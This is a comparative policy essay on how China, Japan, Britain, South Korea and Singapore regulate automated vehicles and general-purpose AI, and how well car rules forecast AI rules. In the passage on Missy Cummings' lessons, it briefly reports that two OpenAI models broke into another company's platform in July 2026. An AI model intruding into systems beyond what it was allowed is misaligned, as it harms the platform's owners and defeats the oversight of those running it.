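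A sample of 1,000 answers gives a fairly precise result. A model that answers acceptably 92 per cent of the time will pass about 99 times in 100, and one that does so 88 per cent of the time will fail about 97 times in 100. Fatal crashes are too rare for a comparable test of a robotaxi, so approval before release is easier to run for forbidden speech than for driving. The test's weakness is that the company writes the questions, which is presumably one reason officials also want their own accounts.

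The list has no category devoted to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, the risks from powerful models that most concern European officials. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, names AI agents among its risks, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the framework has not yet produced a legal instrument for them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that officials could extend the existing assessments to the severe threats missing from the list. They would need different tests, because a model's answers to political questions don't show whether it can break into a computer network.

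### Filings, labels and penalties

China had 64 filed generative AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025). The number reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 on 31 October 2026. Beijing accounts for about a quarter of these.

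Another 955 products had gone through a simpler local registration, which covers applications that call a model someone else has already filed. One general-purpose model can be used in thousands of products, so officials examine the model closely but only register what other companies build on it. Each application must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Each item needs a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata that software can read. Platforms that distribute the material must check for the metadata label.

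The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and security oversight, but it sets no test for models. The amendment also raises fines, which matter more to companies and can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches. The 2023 measures set no fines of their own and refer to this law and others for penalties. Where those laws don't cover a breach, officials can order corrections and then suspend the service.

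Many companies evidently release products without following the rules. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users. In the first stage of a national campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of October. The bulletin does not break the total down, so some of these products may have broken labelling or content rules rather than filing rules. Still, requiring approval before release does not ensure that officials review every product first.

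### What the cities did, and what the centre kept

For automated cars, cities opened streets under provisional rules and ministries later wrote national ones. Generative AI followed a different order.

| Subject | Who moved first | Local role |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the AI industry | Shenzhen and Shanghai, 2022 | Cities and provinces write the rules |
| Generative AI services | Seven central agencies, 2023 | Provincial offices receive filings and register applications |
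| Labels on AI-generated content | Central agencies, 2025 | Local drafts repeat the duty |
| Exports of AI technology | Two ministries, draft of 2026 | None of note |

Eight more provinces and cities were working on AI regulations in 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang. All eight drafts mainly aim to promote the industry, and their safety rules largely restate duties that central agencies had already imposed. But Jiangsu's draft would also require providers to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's interests in fields such as health care and finance, and Hangzhou's seeks to prevent companies from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts would let companies test products of uncertain risk within set limits, the provision most similar to the automated-vehicle pilots.

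The experts Liaowang interviewed want national law to settle who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns training data. China has no general AI statute. The business magazine Caixin reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said on 3 November that the government would speed up work on one.

China's central government alone sets export policy. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).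 The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreign customers only send it requests through an API, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The ministries describe the change as routine and not directed at any country. A separate requirement to register such exports in advance took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

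China's central government did not leave chatbots to the cities, for two reasons. First, the Communist Party regards control of public speech as essential to its rule. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes the Chinese rules as an attempt to control content at its source. Second, the local trials Heilmann describes depend on keeping the damage from a failure local, and a city cannot confine a chatbot as it can a robotaxi. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, only that city had traffic jams, but a chatbot launched in Shenzhen answers people in every province.

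Officials still experimented, but with companies instead of cities. They used the harder filing procedure before any published rule described it. In February 2024 they issued a technical document on testing, and the next year they turned that document into a national standard. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with a research institute of the police ministry. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow later.

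### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Three months before the act passed, a government panel had advised relying on existing law and voluntary measures, and adding binding rules only where those were not enough. The government was also worried that Japan was falling behind. In a 2025 white paper, the communications ministry reported that 26.7 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, against 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China.

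The act requires companies that develop or use AI in their business to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for refusing. When AI infringes people's rights, the government can study the case and give the companies guidance and advice. It cannot order them to change or withdraw a model. Other laws, such as those on copyright and personal data, still apply.

Most of the act organises the government. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes all cabinet ministers. The headquarters prepares a basic plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. The plan's goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The headquarters also issued general guidelines that month on developing and using AI responsibly.

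Japan's industry and communications ministries give more detailed advice in the AI Guidelines for Business, which they first published in April 2024 after consulting companies and academics. The guidelines have separate advice for developers, companies that build services on a model, and businesses that use those services. The guidelines are not binding, and the ministries revise them as the technology changes. Until 2019, Japan handled automated driving the same way, with only guidelines for road tests.

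### Requests to OpenAI and X

Two cases show how the Japanese approach works when a foreign company causes the problem. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips that closely resembled Japanese anime characters. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, raised the possibility of using the new act if the company did not respond. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were producing sexual images of real people on the social network X. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the government had asked X for improvements and would consider legal measures if the situation did not change.

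Both companies tightened their controls, but the Japanese government deserves little of the credit, because OpenAI's chief executive had already promised rights holders more control and several governments were pressing X at once. The European Union later banned AI systems that produce such sexual images without consent, while the Japanese act gave ministers no comparable power.

Ministers are under pressure both to tighten the rules and to loosen them. The government plans to add penalties to the act, while its reform council is looking for rules that hold AI back. Copyright owners have already gone to court. In August 2025 three national newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo for about 2.2 billion yen each. Like the German case over song lyrics, these are disputes between private parties.

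### Checking the forecasts for China and Japan

China's record on automated vehicles led to a forecast that it would issue provisional AI rules before a general statute, except where the central government saw a threat to national security. China did issue "interim" measures first and still has no AI statute. But the exception makes the forecast hard to refute, because the measures list national security among their aims and almost any central rule could do the same. The forecast also missed what matters most to a developer, that national permission is required before release, with no local trial first. It also held that ministries could halt approvals for every company at once, which is untested. The CAC could do this by not accepting filings, but the number of filings has kept rising.

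The forecast for Japan was more accurate, since companies and ministries agreed on the content before the Diet voted, and Japan relied more on guidance than it did for cars. Penalties would count against the forecast only if the government imposed strict duties over industry's open objections. Japan and the European Union both have few leading AI developers, yet Brussels adopted a binding regulation and Tokyo negotiated guidance, which suggests that regulatory habits explain the difference better than industrial interest does. But Japan's low use of AI gave ministers a separate reason to promote the technology first.

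### Political speech and road deaths

A simpler explanation is that governments respond to what a particular product can do. China can let a single city try driverless cars because a crash might kill a few people on one street, but a chatbot can spread forbidden political speech across the whole country, so the central government tests it before release. Japan had to change its traffic law anyway, but the harms also differed. A faulty car can kill, while the AI harms that reached ministers were copied characters and offensive images. A fixed national culture cannot explain why the same officials and political institutions in each country treated the two technologies differently.

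Chatbots discuss politics everywhere, but the United States, the European Union and Japan do not test their political answers before release. Governments require prior approval because of political speech only where a ruling party treats that speech as a danger. The subject matter explains why one government regulates cars and chatbots differently, but not why different governments regulate the same chatbot differently.

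This reply supports a role for institutions more than for culture in Jasanoff's or Kagan's sense. A one-party state's interest in censorship would be enough to produce the Chinese rules, whatever the public expects of experts or firms expect of officials. Existing law also shaped the rules. China already held websites responsible for their content, and since 2018 it had required security assessments of online services that could sway public opinion. The CAC extended those requirements to chatbots, much as the European Union extended type approval to driverless cars.

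## Britain, South Korea and Singapore as further tests

Britain, South Korea and Singapore have each written rules for automated vehicles and for AI, and the forecasts above don't rely on evidence from any of them. Britain is the hardest case for theories of regulatory culture. Vogel described it as a country that regulated through short statutes and private agreements with industry, yet it now has one of the world's most complete laws on self-driving cars and no general law on AI.

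### Britain's law for self-driving cars

In 2018 the government asked two independent law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law on automated vehicles. The three-year review led to 75 recommendations (Burges Salmon, *Automated vehicles*). The main ones were a new act of parliament and a clear line between features that assist a driver and features that drive the car, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022). Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act on 20 May 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) describes its passage as relatively uncontroversial.

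Under the act, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle if at least one of its features can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A statement of safety principles will guide that judgement. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the two aims these principles must serve: authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain must be safer with the vehicles than without them. Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second, because robotaxis that drove very well could still increase the number of crashes if they drew enough passengers away from trains and buses.

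Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the feature is on. This immunity can continue after the car hands back control. For example, if the system enters a junction too fast and asks the human to take over, and the car then crashes, the human commits no offence unless their own driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. In China, liability during a handover is still unsettled.

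Victims claim from the car's insurer under an earlier act of 2018. The transport secretary can also order a company that breaks the rules to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance", according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This might cover a case like Wuhan's, where a hundred stalled robotaxis held up other drivers.

Several other provisions address problems that regulators elsewhere were not prepared for. A company commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information, as Cruise did in its federal crash report. Companies may not market driver assistance as self-driving, a practice China's industry ministry had to ban after the Xiaomi crash. Government inspectors will investigate crashes to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Germany's ethics commission had wanted an independent agency to do this.

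### A permit that nobody has used

Most of the act is not yet in force. When it passed, the Department for Transport suggested that self-driving vehicles could be on the road by 2026, but the government now plans to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. It has brought forward one part, a permit for passenger services, which companies have been able to apply for since 15 May 2026. Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026).

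The national government grants the permit. If the service resembles a taxi, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger service permits*, 2026). In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to make the whole decision. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee doubted that safety records from American cities would carry over to London's roads, and noted that TfL had given no date for publishing its guidance on consent. The Department for Transport told the committee in July that it had no plans to change the division of powers.

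Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under the older private hire rules, which require a licensed driver in the seat. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that by then no company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London. Like Germany, Britain had a comprehensive law well before it had a driverless service.

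### Why an informal regulator wrote a detailed statute

As in Japan, existing law left the government little choice but to legislate. Dangerous driving, speeding and running a red light are crimes that a driver commits, and a ministry cannot move criminal responsibility from a person to a company by issuing guidance. Taxi law was also written for cars with drivers. A code of practice was enough for trials, because a human was still responsible for the car, but a service without a driver needed an act of parliament.

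Industry also wanted the law. The government promoted it as a way to win investment, saying the industry could be worth up to £42 billion and provide 38,000 jobs by 2035. A company deciding where to launch wants to know who will pay and who could go to prison after a crash, and it can learn that better from a detailed statute than from sympathetic officials.

The label "informal" may also be out of date. The political scientist Michael Moran argued in *The British Regulatory State* (2003) that the private, gentlemanly regulation Vogel observed was already collapsing by the 1980s, as formal agencies and statutory duties replaced it. The Online Safety Act of 2023, which has more than 200 sections, fits Moran's account better than Vogel's.

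The Automated Vehicles Act keeps parts of the older style, however. Its "careful and competent" standard is general, and ministers will fill in the detail after consulting companies and others. The Law Commissions fit Jasanoff's description of experts working towards consensus within limits set by parliament well, since they consulted three times and their proposals met little opposition.

### Principles and voluntary tests for AI

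Britain has taken a different course with AI. A white paper of March 2023 set out five non-binding principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. The data protection authority would deal with personal data, for instance, and the medicines regulator with medical devices. Before the 2024 election the government said it would legislate only if it found existing safeguards inadequate, doubted that companies would carry out voluntary measures, and concluded that its legal powers could not deal with the risk (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*). Labour won the election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

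Britain's main instrument for these models is the AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023, which has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests models before release, but only if companies let it, whereas a vehicle authority does not have to negotiate to keep its access to the cars it approves. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the American government to "retain access" for the institute, and that it was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

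Two parliamentary committees have called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the rules for advanced AI. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports, no power to stop a release and weak arrangements for compensation. The Automated Vehicles Act covers the equivalent of all five for cars, so British officials can evidently write such rules.

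On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international safeguards covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

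The first binding powers over AI developers may instead come through a cyber security bill. In October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Parliament would be granting wide powers over AI in a bill mainly about hospitals, energy and water, which would be odd for a government that has avoided a general statute.

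### South Korea: a framework law for each technology

South Korea's National Assembly passed an act to promote commercial automated vehicles in April 2019, and it took effect in May 2020. A city or province applies for a pilot zone, and the national transport ministry decides after a committee reviews the plan. Within the zone, a company can get permission to charge fares and to use vehicles that do not meet every ordinary safety standard. The ministry designated the first six zones in November 2020, and there were more than 40 by 2025. As in China, local governments propose trials and a ministry controls them, but in South Korea a statute sets out the exemptions available to companies.

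The ministry issued a safety standard for level 3 cars in December 2019, before the UN adopted its own. Since 2020 a special committee has investigated crashes of automated vehicles. Since March 2025, companies have been able to get level 4 vehicles certified and sell them to businesses and public bodies, although no full safety standard for such vehicles yet existed. Most passenger services still carried a safety driver. In January 2026 the ministry announced plans to open the whole city of Gwangju to about 200 test vehicles.

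The AI Basic Act similarly combines support for an industry with conditions on it. The assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a representative there.

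Further duties apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, recruitment, lending and transport. Companies must have a risk management plan, provide human oversight and, where technically possible, explain the system's results. When the act took effect, officials said that level 4 vehicles were the only clear example of high-impact AI so far. South Korea thus applies its AI law to driverless cars, which the European Union leaves almost entirely to vehicle law.

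In its first months the act has worked much like guidance. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the science ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. It also said that during that time it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as serious harm to people. The ministry opened a help desk for companies unsure of their duties. When the support group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, only 2 per cent had a plan for complying. The ministry can, however, start issuing fines in 2027 without going back to the assembly.

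### Singapore: permits for cars, toolkits for AI

Singapore changed its Road Traffic Act in February 2017 so that a vehicle no longer needed a human driver. Parliament also let the transport minister make rules that suspend parts of traffic law for approved trials, initially for up to five years. This arrangement, often called a regulatory sandbox, meant the government did not have to write a permanent law for a technology it had little experience with. A company running a trial must have liability insurance or deposit at least S$1.5 million with the Land Transport Authority (LTA), and its vehicles must record data.

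Permission comes in stages. A vehicle must first handle basic manoeuvres on a closed circuit, and its safety driver must show that they can take over. The vehicle must pass harder tests before it may use more difficult roads or run without staff on board. The LTA began with one business district in 2015 and opened about 1,000 km of roads in western Singapore in 2019. In July 2025 the Chinese company WeRide received permission to run a shuttle bus without staff on board at the resort island of Sentosa. Two months later the LTA chose the ride-hailing company Grab and the taxi operator ComfortDelGro to run automated shuttles in the Punggol housing district, initially with safety staff.

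For AI, Singapore's government has relied on advice and software. It published a non-binding model governance framework in 2019, followed by non-binding versions for generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in January 2026. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems for fairness, robustness and explainability and to check their procedures against a list of principles. The toolkit does not set a pass mark. Its first tests suited systems that classify or predict, such as loan-scoring software, so in 2024 the government added Project Moonshot, which tests language models with benchmarks and adversarial prompts.

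Singapore does pass AI laws when it sees a specific danger. In October 2024 parliament banned realistic AI-generated or manipulated videos, images and recordings of candidates during elections, in time for the 2025 general election. As in China, a threat to politics quickly led to binding rules, but Singapore's did not cover chatbots in general.

### Which features carry over

The table compares each country's rules for cars with its rules for general-purpose AI.

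| | Britain | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Different: authorisation before use; no approval for models | Different: permits and certification; no approval for models | Different: staged tests; no compulsory tests |
| Form | Different: statute; principles | Same: framework statutes | Different: law and permits; voluntary frameworks |
| Forum | Same: ministers and expert bodies | Same: ministries | Same: government agencies |
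| Level of government | Partly the same: national, but cities have a say over taxis | Partly the same: national, but cities propose car trials | No test: a city-state |
| Justification | Same: expert judgement against a general standard | Different: technical standards; companies' risk plans | Same: results of practical tests |

Timing differed in all three countries, as it did in the European Union and California. This is further evidence against a national preference for caution as the explanation.

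All three countries used the same type of forum for automated vehicles and AI, but this is weak evidence for the influence of culture. A match was likely anyway, because ministries and agencies handle most technical regulation in most countries. The matches in how regulators justify decisions are stronger evidence. British officials trust specialists to judge a car or an AI model against a broad standard, and Singapore's agencies ask for demonstrations and build their own means of testing.

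Existing traffic law explains the form of the rules in Britain and Singapore, as it does in Japan, but it cannot explain why South Korea passed an AI statute that no older law required. A better explanation is that South Korea's assembly often passes a law to promote and regulate a new industry while the industry is still small. It did this for intelligent robots in 2008, long before either of the laws compared here.

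## Whether the record on cars can predict rules for AI

Anyone who forecasts AI rules from car rules makes four claims:

1. National habits shaped the rules on automated vehicles.
2. Those habits hold from one technology to the next.
3. General-purpose AI presents regulators with a problem similar enough to automated driving.
4. Nothing stronger now outweighs the habits.

The forecast requires all four claims to be true, and the first is only partly true. For cars, national habits help explain who makes the rules, whom they consult and which reasons persuade them, but not how strict the rules are. Forecasts of strictness therefore fail on the first claim, and only forecasts of procedure are worth testing against the other three.

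### Do habits hold from one technology to the next?

Governments that require permission for driverless vehicles mostly do not require it for AI models, so the record on cars did not predict whether they would regulate AI before or after release. It better predicted how they would make the rules. Congress again left regulation to the states, Japanese ministries again settled the content with companies before the Diet voted, and officials in Brussels again preferred bargaining to lawsuits.

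The best objection is that cars are only one possible precedent. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, looks at commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet, which American officials treated very differently. Federal officials approve each type of aircraft before sale, and the states have almost no say. Regulators applied existing laws to genetically modified crops, and Congress shielded internet platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Forecasts of AI rules would have ranged from a federal licence for every model, if based on aircraft, to hardly any rules, if based on the internet.

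A defender of the car forecast could reply that Congress took charge of aviation because aircraft constantly cross state lines, whereas most driving is local. By that reasoning, aviation is the better precedent for AI, because chatbots cross state lines more easily than aircraft. Congress has not so far taken charge of AI as it did of aviation. This fits the forecast from cars but does not show that cars were the right precedent.

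Written law can also make national habits look more different than they are. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, Huq (2025) argues that American and European digital policy differ more in rhetoric than in practice. Five years after the European Union's strict privacy law took effect, national authorities had not decided about 85 per cent of the complaints they had received. The American government, despite its free-market reputation, authorised about $39 billion in 2022 to support chip factories. Written AI rules call for the same caution, because Europe's bind every developer but their effect depends on a small evaluation unit that has been able to enforce them for only four months.

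A country may not even have a single outlook to carry over. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, cites earlier research which found that national stories about AI are remarkably similar in the United States, China, France and Germany, while the visions that guide spending and policy differ strikingly. Interviews with 40 AI experts in the United States, Germany and China, from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society, complicate the second half of that finding. They show sharp disagreement inside each country:

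- In Germany, officials, industry associations and campaign groups hoped that good regulation would secure Europe's independence from American and Chinese technology. Other industry groups and unions found the European approach too general and wanted more cooperation across borders.
- In the United States, government and industry spoke of a race for dominance, and large companies wanted to set their own rules. Academics, campaigners and journalists described AI as a tool that people must control, much as their German counterparts did.
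- In China, many expected AI to solve social problems, but some complained that state support favours large companies over small innovative teams. Interviewees often praised the European privacy law.

Fear of falling behind was common to all three countries. On this evidence, an American campaigner may have more in common with a German academic than with an American executive. But the sample is small and includes no Chinese journalists or campaign groups. The interviews also record only opinions, which become rules only if the people who hold them prevail. Political institutions help decide who prevails, so a country can keep the same procedures while its people disagree about AI. The interviews are therefore evidence against the idea that each country has a shared vision of AI, but much weaker evidence against forecasts of the procedures each country will use to regulate it.

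### How far a language model resembles a car

Five features made automated cars manageable for existing authorities. General-purpose models lack most of them.

| | Automated cars | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Crashes and deaths per mile | No agreed event to count or distance to divide by |
| Defined place of use | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Unknown at release |
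| Existing agency | Vehicle authorities with decades of experience | Mostly new, small offices; China is the exception |
| Physical product | Officials can refuse to import or register it | Users reach it over the internet or download it |
| Local operation | A city or state can suspend a service | One service answers users everywhere |

Even for cars, counting harm does not settle how safe they need to be. The ITF cites one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. A fleet with one death per 100 million miles would beat American drivers but do worse than British ones. The comparison should also allow for the age of the cars and the kind of road, because robotaxis are new and drive in selected areas. The ITF also doubts that the public would accept fewer deaths overall if most of those still killed were children or emergency workers. Still, officials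 who disagree about cars can argue over the same numbers, and nobody has comparable numbers for a language model.

General-purpose AI's lack of a defined use affects the rules most directly. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system built for one task can be tested against a clear target on a limited range of inputs, and other evaluators can repeat the test. Driving only partly meets these conditions, but a driving system still has one task. A general-purpose model has no single task, and benchmark questions are often quite unlike what people use it for. Regulators who target the model itself therefore have to rely on technical properties such as computing power, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm. The paper calls the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

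The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have different regulatory habits, but all use training compute to decide which models the heaviest duties apply to. The nature of the product seems to explain this choice better than national habit does. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Such rules would be more like car rules, because officials could specify what the system is for.

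The agency in charge matters too. China had an agency with power over such a product, but the United States, the European Union and Japan did not, so they set up new bodies or relied on ministries with other work. A new office has had no time to form habits, so a vehicle authority's record is a weak guide to how the new office will behave.

The last two differences favour central governments, because a city that can suspend a robotaxi service has no similar power over a chatbot. American states are the exception, and California has unusual leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

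Cars and AI models share one important problem: their software can change after it is approved. The ITF warns that a driving system may alter its own code as it learns from new data, so that it is no longer the system that was certified. An ordinary software update or a new sensor can have the same effect. In response, vehicle regulators have begun to supervise manufacturers' procedures and monitor cars in use, as well as approving the product. Europe's code of practice for AI developers relies on similar methods. The record on cars is therefore a better guide to how officials will examine an AI company than to whether they will license its models.

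### Opposite lessons from the same cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, drew five lessons for AI in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023).

- Automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer.
- Failures are hard to predict. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints that two Tesla models braked for no apparent reason.
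- Statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- Models need constant upkeep. A Cruise car hit an articulated bus in March 2023 because its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary one.
- Faults can affect a whole system, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and blocked traffic.

Cummings wanted regulators to set operating boundaries, issue permits and hire people who understand the technology. She did not want a ban or a pause.

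Her fifth lesson has held up best. About a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan three years later after the same kind of failure. The lesson also applies to language models, since a fault in one model can appear in thousands of products at once. Cummings also wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a self-driving car can kill you, a comparison that has aged badly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into another company's platform. The break-in makes her case for oversight stronger and her remedy harder to apply, because a general-purpose model has no natural operating boundary. Regulators could perhaps set boundaries for particular products, such as by barring an AI agent from payment systems.

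Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer reach the opposite conclusion in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They note that more than 278,000 people died on American roads between 2018 and 2024, after Congress had failed to pass its two bills on automated vehicles. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but believe that earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They therefore conclude that Congress should stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch AI models.

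The general point is sound, since delaying a safer technology also leads to deaths. But the bills probably would not have put many more robotaxis on the road, because the low limit on exempted cars never held Waymo back. Whatever Congress did, the technology was also not ready in 2018 to replace enough human driving to prevent many deaths. Almost 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and preventing even 1 per cent of those deaths would have required a fleet that never killed anyone to replace about 33 billion miles of human driving a year. That is about 250 times Waymo's pace in California in the third quarter of 2026.

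Cummings, Frazier and Thierer argue about what governments should do rather than predict what they will do. But lawmakers listen to such arguments, and Frazier and Thierer have testified before Congress. If Congress took their advice on AI, it would pass the kind of statute that the record on cars suggests it will not pass.

### Bradford's three models

The best-known account of how large powers regulate digital technology is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023). Bradford's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, sets out the book's three models. The American model is market-driven, the Chinese state-driven and the European rights-driven. Bradford expected the American model to lose ground, leaving the world to choose between the European and Chinese models.

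Recent events fit some of the three models better than others. The American model explains why Congress has passed no general AI statute, but not why the government bars Chinese-linked driving software or why a Senate draft would let officials block unsafe AI models. In a 2025 reply to reviewers of *Digital Empires*, Bradford admitted that she had not foreseen the political change in the United States. One reviewer, Stefania Di Stefano, had argued that the Trump administration was copying elements of China's state-driven model. Bradford had already noted in the book that American trade restrictions resembled Beijing's methods.

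Bradford also worried that the European Union was losing confidence in its own approach. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had turned the debate towards competitiveness, and the Union had shelved a planned law on liability for AI. The July 2026 delays to the rules for high-risk systems support this concern. But the Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, so its retreat has been partial.

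The Chinese model has held up best, since chatbots in China must still satisfy officials before they are released to the public. Huq also considers it the most persuasive of the three models, because the Communist Party has long used whatever tools it had for political control. Huq finds the labels "market-driven" and "rights-driven" too flexible to explain much, and thinks governments' interests matter more than their ideas.

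The American case is the most instructive for forecasting. Federal attitudes to AI changed with the president in 2025, so a forecast based on ideology would have had to change too. But the division of power between Congress, the president and the states stayed the same, and neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump got a general AI law through Congress.

### Forces that could outweigh habit

Competition between the United States and China is the most obvious pressure on their AI rules, but it has not led Beijing to relax its tests of chatbots. Its effect is clearer in trade policy, such as China's proposed export controls on AI. It may yet change how the United States makes its rules, because the race with China is one of the main arguments for a single national law. Frazier and Thierer warn that China could pull ahead simply by giving its companies a more consistent legal environment.

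Governments elsewhere have less leverage over the leading AI developers because most of them are concentrated in those two countries. Officials in Germany and Japan could consult their own carmakers, which had factories and workers there. On AI they deal mostly with foreign companies, which can withhold a model or release it later, and Britain's government testers depend on such companies for access. But the European Union, which has few leading developers, still adopted binding duties for all leading developers, including foreign ones. Its large market probably gives it more leverage than Britain or Singapore has, so the concentration of developers should disrupt the regulatory habits of smaller countries most.

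European rules can also spread to other jurisdictions, which Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Companies may apply European standards everywhere to save money, and other governments may copy the text. Colorado's AI law of 2024 grouped systems by risk much as the European Act does. Huq accepts such examples but doubts that they matter much, because software companies can easily offer different versions in different countries. China borrowed terms from the European privacy law and kept only what served the party's purposes. South Korea's "high-impact" category resembles the European "high-risk" one, but its ministry has postponed fines. In these cases, governments borrowed European text but kept their own procedures.

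These three forces all affect what AI rules contain, but so far none has changed who makes the rules in the countries compared here. A federal statute that displaced state law would be the first clear exception.

### Forecasts that could still fail

Some of the forecasts made from the car record remain open, and the dates below make it harder to excuse a miss later.

| Forecast | What would refute it | Date |
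|---|---|---|
| Congress does not displace state AI laws | A federal statute that does so | 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends |
| European officials and developers settle most disputes by negotiation | Developers challenge most of the AI Office's fines and orders in court | August 2028, after two years of enforcement |
| Japanese companies and ministries agree on penalties before the Diet votes | Ministers impose them over industry's open objections | The vote on the planned amendment |
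| China's ministries can halt approvals for every AI company at once | After a serious failure, they try to do so and cannot | None; it depends on such a failure |
| Governments tighten rules after visible failures | None of them adopts a binding rule in response to the break-in that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 | October 2027 |

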